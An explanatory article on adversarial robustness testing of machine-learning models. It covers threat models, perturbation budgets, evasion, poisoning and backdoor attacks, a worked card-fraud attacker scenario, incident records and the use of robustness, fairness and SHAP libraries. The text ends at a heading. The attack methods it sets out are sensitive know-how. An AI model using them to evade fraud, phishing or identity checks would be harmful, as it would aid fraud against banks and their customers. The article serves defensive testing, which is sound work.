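# Adversarial robustness testing of deployed models, and its use alongside fairness and explainability tools

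## What adversarial robustness testing covers

Adversarial robustness testing measures how a machine-learning model behaves when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. An ordinary test measures clean accuracy, the share of a sample of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. A model can have very high clean accuracy and still be easy for a determined person to fool, because clean accuracy is averaged over typical inputs, which such a person does not submit.

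*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the field that the US standards agency NIST publishes as AI 100-2, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had demonstrated them on the simple linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a more general method, which uses the gradient calculations that train a neural network to find small input changes that defeat it. Later researchers misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face-recognition system with printed eyeglass frames. Fraudsters have used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, some with masks or deepfakes and some with pictures of other people.

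### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one category to another. An invented lender makes both ideas concrete. Suppose its model scores every loan application as

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in current job

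with income and debt in tens of thousands of euros, and approves any score of 5 or more. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which the score is exactly 5. An applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 13,000 and half a year in the job scores 8 − 3.9 + 0.5 = 4.6, and the model declines the loan.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. To test for one, the tester has to fix how large an alteration counts. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the original input, *d* for some measure of distance between inputs, and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. The formal question is then whether any *x′* exists such that

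$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

Suppose the declined applicant's budget is 0.1 on each of the three figures, which allows changes of up to 1,000 euros each in income and debt and about five weeks in time in the job. Changing every figure by the full 0.1 in the applicant's favour adds 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 to the score, bringing it to 5.2, and the model approves. With a budget of 0.05, the applicant can gain at most 0.3, which is not enough for approval. The threshold is a budget of 0.4 ÷ 6, or roughly 0.067.

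The definition only makes sense if the change to the input doesn't change the right answer. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign. An applicant who understates a debt still owes it, but if the applicant pays it off, a resulting change in the model's decision is legitimate. Testers usually start from inputs that the model gets right, so that any changed answer is wrong.

For a linear score, simple arithmetic shows whether a suitable *x′* exists. A neural network that classifies images has a curved boundary in many thousands of dimensions, so the tester must either search for *x′* by running attacks or prove that none exists. An attack that finds one answers the question, but if it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Certified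 robustness is a proof that no change within the budget alters the output on a given input. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) divides defences the same way, into empirical and certified. Proofs are stronger evidence but harder to obtain. Formal verification scales poorly to large networks, and randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier's majority answer under added noise, typically covers only a subset of the test inputs.

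### Four families of attack

Changing the input is one of several ways to attack a machine-learning system. The NIST taxonomy divides attacks on predictive models, which classify or forecast, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It places model extraction and inference attacks under privacy. IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a widely known software library for this kind of testing, treats extraction and inference as separate families, which gives it four.

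| Family | What the attacker touches | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The inputs to a finished model | A wrong output, or a particular one |
| Poisoning | The training data, or the model's parameters | A model that performs badly in general, or only on chosen inputs |
| Extraction | The query interface | The model's parameters or design, or a working copy |
| Inference | Usually the query interface | Facts about the training data, such as whether it held a given person's record |

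The families of attack overlap in practice. An attacker who extracts a good copy of a model can use the copy's parameters to compute evasion attacks, then try them on the original. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input, which requires access to both the training data and the input. Poisoning is also possible after release if the developer keeps retraining the model on user input. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

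Robustness testing of a deployed model keeps the model fixed and varies only its inputs. It therefore mainly covers evasion and its counterparts for language models, such as prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in the text that a model reads. The reason for this focus is practical, since anyone who can use a deployed model can usually choose its inputs, while only a few people can reach its training data. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, catalogued 28 open-source tools released between 2016 and 2025 and found that most also focus on evasion, and on deep learning, with less support for language models.

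Energy-latency attacks don't fit neatly into one family. They work only through the model's inputs, but they aim to make it run slowly and use more energy, so a test that only counts wrong outputs will miss them.

### Deliberate and accidental change

Natural robustness is steady performance under changes that nobody intended, such as noise, weather, a new scanner, or gradual shifts in customer behavior. A camera system that misreads a stop sign in fog, for example, is not robust in this sense. According to *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), most audits of natural robustness for images follow a scheme that began with 15 types of simulated corruption, each at five levels of severity. The tester applies the corruptions and records how far accuracy falls. An adversarial test instead looks for the most damaging change within the budget, even if that change is very unlikely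 to occur by chance.

Neither result can substitute for the other. A test that allows only a small change to each pixel excludes most outdoor conditions, since snowfall can greatly alter large parts of an image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that bounded changes cannot capture the ways data vary in natural environments. Protection against adversarial changes also does not reliably extend to natural ones. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, is a standard defence against evasion. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which this training made models less robust to a shift between training and test data, but shows that adversarial changes can improve that robustness in specific regimes. A tester cannot predict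 which effect will occur in a given model, so it is sensible to measure both kinds of robustness.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of the robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A claim that a model "is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what"). Which changes matter depends on the use. Protection from attackers is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. The aspect of performance to protect also varies. A video filter for children should almost never let a harmful clip through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shop may put up with false alarms from a shoplifting detector if it catches most thieves.

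### What fairness and explainability tools measure

Fairness tools compare groups of people. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, set out the usual vocabulary. A favourable label is an outcome that benefits the person, such as a loan. A protected attribute, such as sex or race, divides the population into groups, and the privileged group is the one that has historically had a systematic advantage. A group fairness metric is a number that compares the model's outcomes or errors between such groups. One of the simplest is the ratio of selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome:

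$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{unprivileged group})}{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{privileged group})}$$

A value of 1 means equal rates, and a value below 1 means the privileged group does better. If the invented lender approves 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Bellamy and colleagues call this measure disparate impact. It does not account for who would have repaid. Another of their metrics, equal opportunity difference, accounts for repayment by comparing the groups' true positive rates, which for a lender means the share of good borrowers in each group who get a loan. The toolkit they describe held over 71 such metrics, because no single metric suits every context and no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

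Explainability tools deal with how a model arrives at its outputs. A common form is the attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the model's output on one input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For feature *i* the attribution is

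$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f_{S \cup \{i\}} - f_S\bigr)$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset that excludes feature *i*, and *f* with a subscript is the expected output given only the features in that subset. The attribution for feature *i* is the change in expected output when *i* is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output.

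For a linear score with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its value minus the average, with the subtraction done first. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50,000 euros, owes 20,000 and has three years in the job, which gives a score of 7. The declined applicant's attributions are 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for income, −3 × (1.3 − 2) = +2.1 for debt and 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 for time in the job. Together they lower the score from 7 to 4.6.

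The lender can now ask three separate questions about one model: whether someone who controls the input can change the decision within a stated budget, whether groups of people fare differently on ordinary inputs, and which features account for a particular output. The example shows why answering one does not answer the others. The attribution shows that the applicant's short time in the job lowered the score most, while the applicant's debt raised it. Yet an attacker with the same budget on every figure gains most by understating the debt, because its weight is 3 and the weight on years is 1. The selection-rate ratio is calculated over a whole population, so studying a single applicant cannot produce it. The ratio can also be exactly 1 even if any applicant could change the model's decision with a small lie.

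Vassilev and colleagues report trade-offs between robustness and each of accuracy, fairness and explainability, and recommend that anyone proposing a new defence evaluate these attributes together. For example, a lender that hardens its model against evasion may unintentionally change how approval rates differ between groups.

IBM built separate open-source toolkits for robustness, fairness and explainability: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and AI Explainability 360 (AIX360). It then donated all three to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's umbrella body for open-source AI projects. LF AI (2020) announced on 22 September 2020 that its technical council had approved them as incubation projects, which moved them from IBM's control to vendor-neutral governance. They remained separate libraries, though people often mention them together. *Bridging Ethical Principles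 and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) still names them among its example tools for fairness, robustness and explainability. Even well-known robustness tools may not be actively maintained. Of the 28 that Owotogbe and colleagues examined, only five counted as active on 21 January 2026, meaning that their main code had changed in the previous 180 days. The inactive tools included CleverHans, which has over 6,400 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

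### The model and the system around it

The definitions so far concern a model, but an attacker faces the whole system around it. In the lender's system, preprocessing code fills in missing values and converts units before the formula runs. The system then compares the score with an approval threshold, which the lender can change without retraining anything. A fallback rule may also send every score between 4.5 and 5.5 to a loan officer, who can ask for payslips.

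These parts can make the system safer than the model alone. The applicant who pushed a score from 4.6 to 5.2 successfully manipulated the formula, but both scores lie in the band for review, so the same officer gets the file either way. The surrounding parts can also create new vulnerabilities. If the preprocessing code rounds debt to the nearest 10,000 euros, an applicant who declares 14,900 instead of 15,100 gains three points by understating the debt by 200 euros. Testers would miss this flaw if they fed numbers straight into the formula.

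A commercial detector of phishing pages shows the same arrangement in real use. Vassilev and colleagues describe it, drawing on a 2023 study by Apruzzese and others. The detector combines several models and passes the pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Those 100 pages had made the classifier uncertain, but they had not got past the system, because a person was going to review them. The sample cannot show how many adversarial pages did get past, because a page that the detector confidently misclassified would not have been sent to the analysts.

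## Specifying the system, the attacker and the allowed changes

Before testing, the tester writes a threat model that states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. This settles what counts as a successful attack. The phishing pages that confused one model but still reached an analyst, for example, could count as successful or failed attacks, depending on what the tester meant to measure. The threat model should be specific enough that two testers working from it separately would run much the same test. Readers also need it to interpret the result, because a robust accuracy of 60% against an attacker with five guesses is a very different finding from 60% against one who has a copy of the model.

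### What a threat model has to fix

The tester first has to choose whether to test the model alone or the system around it. Testing the model alone is cheaper and locates a weakness more precisely, but it can give the tester access that no attacker has. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers. The first layers are there to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is mostly used. A tester who sends 100,000 queries straight to that layer bypasses the earlier layers that would have stopped an attacker.

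The next thing to specify is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer and is therefore at least as hard. For a model with only two outputs, the direction of the error matters instead. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and usually gains nothing when ordinary mail lands in the spam folder, so a test that pools the two errors obscures how often spam gets through, which is the figure the operator needs.

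Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also ask whether the attacker can choose the starting input. Getting one particular message through a spam filter is harder than getting any advert through. An attacker who can choose freely may not need to alter anything. If a model gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker submitting unaltered ones will find an error after about 20 tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that defences make it easier when they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

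The attacker's knowledge of the model has a large effect on the result. In a white-box test the attacker knows the model's parameters, and in a black-box test the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In a grey-box test the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of which features the model uses but not of its parameters. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an experiment in which grey-box attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

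Which parts of the system the attacker can alter may matter just as much. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) attacked detectors of phishing websites. Some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks, but an attacker who could alter both the web page and the features that the detector computes from it could reduce the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.

The tester also has to set how many queries the attacker gets and what the system returns after each one, since a numerical score reveals more than a yes or no. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but this can mislead. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter 10 phishing websites so that they looked the same in a browser but 7 models each rated them as legitimate. A full solution took at least 70 queries. According to Apruzzese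 and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used fewer queries, but a criminal who pays for working hours might well prefer the third-place team's attack.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most published tests limit the attacker with one of three measures. Write δ for the difference between the altered input and the original, and δᵢ for the change in feature *i*. Then

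$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of features with } \delta_i \ne 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 counts how many features changed, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Take a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a value of 1 on all three measures. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 of 10,000, an L2 of 1 and an L∞ of 0.01. The two changes have the same L2, even though the first is a white speck and the second is a haze that nobody would notice.

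L∞ makes sense when the attacker can alter every feature slightly and all the features share a scale, as pixels do. The lender's budget of 0.1 on each figure was an L∞ limit. L0 suits an attacker who can alter only a few features but by any amount, such as a spammer swapping a handful of words. L2 is most natural for signals like audio, where the total energy of the added noise matters.

None of the three measures is a good guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under all three. They also attacked a well-known defence for a model that reads handwritten digits, built to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. By changing only background pixels, which left the digit legible, they reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image was nearly as damaging,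 and an attacker with no knowledge of the model needed a median of six queries to find an error this way. These results don't contradict the original robustness figure, which covered only L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

Their alternative is to define the allowed changes by what the attacker must preserve. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A malware author can rewrite nearly all of a program if it still does its damage, so the attack researcher Nicholas Carlini (2021) noted that these distance limits "don't matter" for malware. A person on a banned list needs a disguise that guards will take for an ordinary face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has no such constraint and can hold anything up to the camera.

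### Limits for tabular data

Tables of business data fit the distance measures even less well. An L2 distance that adds euros to years has no meaning, and rescaling the columns only hides the problem. There is also no merchant halfway between a grocer and a jeweller. Instead of one budget, the tester needs rules for each field. An altered record *x′* is allowed only if

$$\begin{aligned} x'_i &= x_i && \text{for fields the attacker cannot alter}\\ l_j \le x'_j &\le u_j && \text{for fields the attacker controls}\\ x'_k &= g_k(x') && \text{for fields that the system computes from others} \end{aligned}$$

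Here *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest valid values, and *g* is the system's own formula. For a category such as merchant type, a list of valid values replaces the range.

Testers most often forget the fields that are computed from others. If a record holds the number of data packets, their average size and the total bytes sent, an attacker cannot change one of these values without changing at least one other. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives correlated and constrained features as one reason why gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. A test that ignores the constraints will count records that could not exist as successes. The simplest safeguard is to alter the raw event and run it through the real preprocessing code, which recalculates every dependent field.

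### A worked example: card fraud

A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve or decline card payments. The model takes as input the amount, the time, the merchant and the age of the account. It also uses two computed fields: the amount divided by the card's average payment over the past month, and the number of attempts in the past hour. The bank blocks a card after five declined attempts. A thief with stolen card details controls the amount, time and merchant, but not the account's age or past spending.

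| | Specification for this attacker | A typical default test |
|---|---|---|
| Under test | Preprocessing, model and blocking rule | Model alone |
| Goal | An approved payment of at least 200 euros | Any changed answer |
| Starting point | A stolen card picked at random | A random record from the test data |
| Knowledge | No parameters; sees only "approved" or "declined" | Sees the model's score, or its parameters |
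| Attempts | Five per card | Thousands per record |
| Free to change | Amount (200 euros up to the card's limit), time (next 48 hours), merchant (any that takes the card) | Every field, within ε |
| Fixed | Account age, past spending | Nothing |
| Recalculated | Ratio to average payment, attempts in past hour | Nothing |
| Reported result | Share of cards that yield a qualifying payment | Share of records whose answer changes |

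The floor of 200 euros matters more than it may seem. Without it, a search would simply cut the amount to one euro, which the model approves and which earns the thief almost nothing. (Thieves do make tiny payments to check that a card works, but that is a different goal and needs its own test.)

The number of attempts changes the result even more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 1%, a thief who gets five attempts per card succeeds on 4.9% of cards, and one who gets 1,000 succeeds on more than 99.9%. The default test would therefore make the model look defenceless, while the bank would see about one card in twenty get through. In practice the attempts are not independent. Each one raises the count for the past hour, which makes the next less likely to pass, though a thief also learns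 from every refusal.

The default test is still useful, because the limit of five attempts applies to each card, not to each thief. Someone with 1,000 stolen cards can use 200 of them to make 1,000 experimental queries, then apply what they learn to the other 800. Say each card's details cost 20 euros. Random guessing brings in an average of 9.80 euros a card (4.9% of 200 euros), which is less than the card cost. If the experiments uncover a pattern that works half the time on the first try, the remaining cards bring in an average of at least 100 euros each. That is at least 64,000 euros after subtracting what those cards cost, compared with the 4,000 euros spent on the cards used in the experiments. The bank should therefore run the five-attempt test twice, once with a thief who starts with no knowledge and once with a thief who has already learned from other cards.

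### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about how far a test should go beyond what attackers are known to do. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than the literature's favourite scenario of subtly altering the sign to fool a self-driving car. It also works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

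Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. Industry attendees at a 2022 seminar had summed up their experience as "real attackers guess". Research papers rarely covered what guessing costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave any cost in dollars.

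Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on ordinary inputs, and all errors are equally harmful, then robustness is worthwhile only when *z* is smaller than *p* × *A*. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must keep at least 94.05% accuracy, even before counting the extra cost of training. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful, which they call unrealistic. If a successful attack is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary error, robustness is worthwhile in the same example for any accuracy loss below about 16 percentage points.

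Worst-case testing is meant to expose weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Vassilev and colleagues grant that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to learn how a system fares in the worst case. Secrecy about a model can also end suddenly. Raff and colleagues accept that robust models matter once someone has stolen a company's data, or when a vendor ships the model to its customers. The antivirus product Cylance shows the risk of shipping a model. Outsiders found that they could work out its list of trusted files from the product itself, then paste strings from that list into malware to make it pass as harmless. They disclosed the flaw to the company. Attackers also don't need gradients to exploit a weakness that testers found with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's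 malware detection, notes that an attacker could make random changes and keep the most effective ones.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of it in print. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He also thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

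The critics seem right about what attackers mostly do today, although the evidence is weaker than it looks because a successful evasion may leave nothing to report. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Much of the disagreement eases if testers treat the attacker's knowledge and the permitted changes separately. Knowledge can leak and tools get cheaper, so testers can reasonably assume an attacker who knows more than today's attackers do. But an attacker who learns every parameter of the bank's fraud model still can't make an account older. A worst-case test of that model should therefore give the attacker the parameters but keep the limits on changes to the fields.

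### What practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access outsiders have to real systems. They ran an anonymous 43-question survey between April and July 2023, recruiting through social media, personal contacts and online communities. About half of the participants had models in production, and 201 answered every question.

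Only 4.1% of respondents reported a system where outsiders both had the model and could submit inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% reported a system that met the requirements for black-box evasion. Answers on query limits clustered at the extremes, which was more surprising. The table compares them with the minimum number of queries in 11 published black-box attacks.

| Queries open to outsiders | Practitioners' systems | Published attacks needing this many |
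|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

An attack that needs a few hundred queries also works wherever the limit is higher, so most of the published attacks could in principle be used against up to 29% of these systems. The fraud example, with five attempts, is among the 15.5% that allow fewer than 100 queries. Only two of the 11 attacks could work with fewer than 100 queries. But Grosse and colleagues warn against relying on a query limit for safety, because an operator can change it at any time.

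Over half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, far fewer than a typical photograph has, and 37.8% relied on a domain expert, who would be the natural person to set the limits for each field. The survey draws more heavily on Europe and North America, has a margin of error of around six percentage points, and covers only the access that participants knew about. It also excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to language models.

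Earlier surveys were about readiness instead. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

### What recorded incidents show

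The best-known record of attacks is ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques and case studies that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 33 case studies as of September 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports 57. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now has monthly releases and wider coverage of language models and AI agents.

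Some case studies in ATLAS describe tests rather than real attacks, so citing the total as a count of real attacks overstates the threat. In one, reported by Mitchell (2025) in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, the biometrics firm iProov had its own staff defeat identity checks in a test environment. In another, which PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels an exercise, MITRE's own team fooled a commercial face identification service.

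The malicious cases tend to support the critics. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* found that the most common tricks on the phishing pages from the previous section were restyling the company's name (25 times), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). In the costliest case, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people in China hijacked the camera input of a facial recognition check to get into a local government's tax system, set up a shell company and sent out fake invoices. The scheme, which also involved no subtle change to an image, began in 2018 and brought in 77 million dollars. Some attackers bypass the model altogether. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) includes attacks on the computing systems that host AI among recent malicious examples.

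Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, and judged that measures outside the model could have dealt with most of them. But they left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most common kind.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A tester with limited time can start with the realized techniques that fit the system, then add the demonstrated ones, and keep the feasible ones for the worst-case run. The grades depend on what victims notice and choose to report, so a low grade is only weak evidence that nobody is using the technique.

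## Choosing the tools and running them on one model

A threat model also narrows the choice of software. The bank's card-fraud test needs an attack that uses only whether a payment went through, does not change the account's age and stops after five attempts. Testers can get the attack from an open-source library, but they usually have to add these limits themselves.

### How the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox works

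The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a sensible place to start. It includes 74 attacks, while none of the other four tools that Owotogbe and colleagues counted as active has more than 15.

Models come from many frameworks, such as PyTorch for neural networks and scikit-learn for simpler statistical models, and each has its own commands. ART puts a wrapper around each model so that the same commands work on all of them. As Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the wrapper holds the lowest and highest valid input values, any rescaling of the inputs, and a list of defences to apply in order. The wrapper's most important command returns the model's predictions.

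The rest of the library works through the wrapper. An attack module takes a set of inputs, queries the wrapper and returns altered copies. A defence module changes the training data, the inputs or the way the model learns. A metric module reduces the results to a number. For example, *art.metrics* in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes "empirical robustness", the average size of the smallest change that a chosen attack needs to succeed.

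The type of wrapper determines which attacks will run. Black-box attacks need only predictions, so they work on almost any model. Most white-box attacks also need gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Neural networks and logistic regressions have useful gradients, but a random forest doesn't, because its output changes in steps. A tester who wants a worst-case result for a tree-based fraud model therefore has fewer options, though ART includes a verification method for such models.

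A tester can also wrap an ordinary Python function, including one that calls a deployed service. The demonstration notebook *ART BlackBox Classifier* deploys a model and then attacks it using only its predictions.

Wrapping a function also solves the problem of fields that depend on each other. The bank can write a function that takes only the amount, time and merchant. It looks up the account's age and past spending, recalculates the ratio to the average payment, runs the real preprocessing and model, and returns "approved" or "declined". An attack on this function can't make the account older, because age isn't one of its inputs. The function can also reject every payment after the fifth declined attempt. Most of ART's black-box attacks would fail with so few queries, so for the five-attempt test the bank would do better to submit a list of plausible guesses.

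The default settings need care. In the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, two standard attacks, AutoAttack and Auto-PGD, have a perturbation budget called "eps", which defaults to 0.3. That is a large change for an image with brightness from 0 to 1, but only 30 cents for a column of payments in euros. Both attacks also accept a mask that marks the features they must not change. In the boundary attack, "epsilon" is the size of the first step towards the original input and doesn't limit the total change. A reader who sees "epsilon = 0.01" in a test report could easily think that the attack was only allowed to make very small changes.

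### One run on census data

*Robustness of a binary classification Model*, a tutorial from Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, shows a complete run with a similar library. The model is a logistic regression that uses 10 columns of US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Like the invented lender's formula, it gives each column a weight.

The tutorial trains a pipeline that rescales the columns and then applies the regression. It wraps the pipeline's prediction function, runs two black-box attacks on the test rows, and compares the predictions before and after the attacks. One attack, HopSkipJump, has access only to the model's predicted class. The other, Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), also has access to the predicted probability, which it uses to estimate gradients.

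To save time, the tutorial tests only 46 people. The last column of the table recalculates its results over all of them.

| | Still correct | "Adversarial accuracy" in the tutorial | Share of all 46 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 35 | – | 76.1% |
| After ZOO | 26 | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| After HopSkipJump | 8 | 22.9% | 17.4% |

In the tutorial, the ZOO attack overturned 9 of the model's 35 correct answers. The printed accuracy figures make the attack appear to have almost no effect, falling only from 76.1% to 74.3%, because the two percentages have different denominators. Holistic AI's source code calculates adversarial accuracy only over rows that the model first got right. Robust accuracy, as defined here, covers every row and is 56.5% for this attack.

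ZOO had more information than HopSkipJump but did much worse, so its result probably reflects a weak search more than a strong model. The HopSkipJump result is also flawed, because the tutorial sets no budget and no mask, so the attack could change any of the 10 columns by any amount. The rescaling happens inside the pipeline, so the attack works on the original columns and measures distance by adding up changes in different units. The run shows that the software works and that the model's answers can change, but it doesn't correspond to any particular attacker.

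### Passing the same model to the other two libraries

A fairness library can test the census model right away, because the data already include each person's sex. AI Fairness 360 takes two copies of the test rows, one with the true labels and one with the model's predicted labels, so it doesn't need the model itself. The user also specifies which group is privileged and which label is favourable. The favourable label is easy to get backwards. In a credit model, a prediction of 1 often means that the applicant will default, so a high rate of 1s is bad for the group.

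SHAP needs the model's prediction function, the rows to explain and a background sample of other rows. The background sample defines the average output from which the attributions start, and a different sample gives different attributions for the same person. (ART has a metric called SHAPr, but it measures privacy leakage and explains nothing about individual predictions.)

ART queries the model as a function, AI Fairness 360 reads a list of decisions the model has already made, and SHAP usually explains the model's score. This makes it easy to test three slightly different models by accident.

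| Keep the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version | Someone retrains the model between tests and saves it under the old name |
| Preprocessing | One test fills in missing values differently, or runs on rescaled inputs while another runs on raw ones |
| Data split | One test includes rows from the training data, on which the model does unusually well |
| Decision threshold | One test uses the library's default and another uses the threshold in operation |

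The threshold is probably the easiest to miss. Suppose the invented lender raises its approval threshold from 5 to 5.5 after the robustness test but before the fairness test. The applicant who scored 4.6 now needs a budget of 0.15 on each figure to get a loan, up from 0.067. The robustness result is therefore out of date, while the selection rates in the fairness test reflect the new threshold. The SHAP attributions don't reveal the mismatch, because they explain the score rather than the decision and so don't change with the threshold.

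Software defaults can cause the same error even if nobody changes anything. The standard prediction command for a logistic regression in scikit-learn picks whichever of two answers has a probability above 50%. If the bank declines any payment with a fraud probability above 20%, an attack that uses the standard command will search for the wrong boundary.

The three tests don't need the same number of rows. Attacks are slow, while group comparisons need many people. If 15 of the 46 people in the tutorial were women, a single changed prediction would move the women's selection rate by almost seven percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to run the fairness test on the whole test set and the attacks on a random part of it, keeping a list of the row numbers so that the tester can match the results for each person.

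A simple check catches most mismatches. The tester calculates clean accuracy on the same rows in both the robustness and fairness runs and confirms that the two figures are identical. For SHAP, a row's attributions plus the average output should equal the deployed model's score for that row, apart from any small approximation error.

### AI Verify and its sample report

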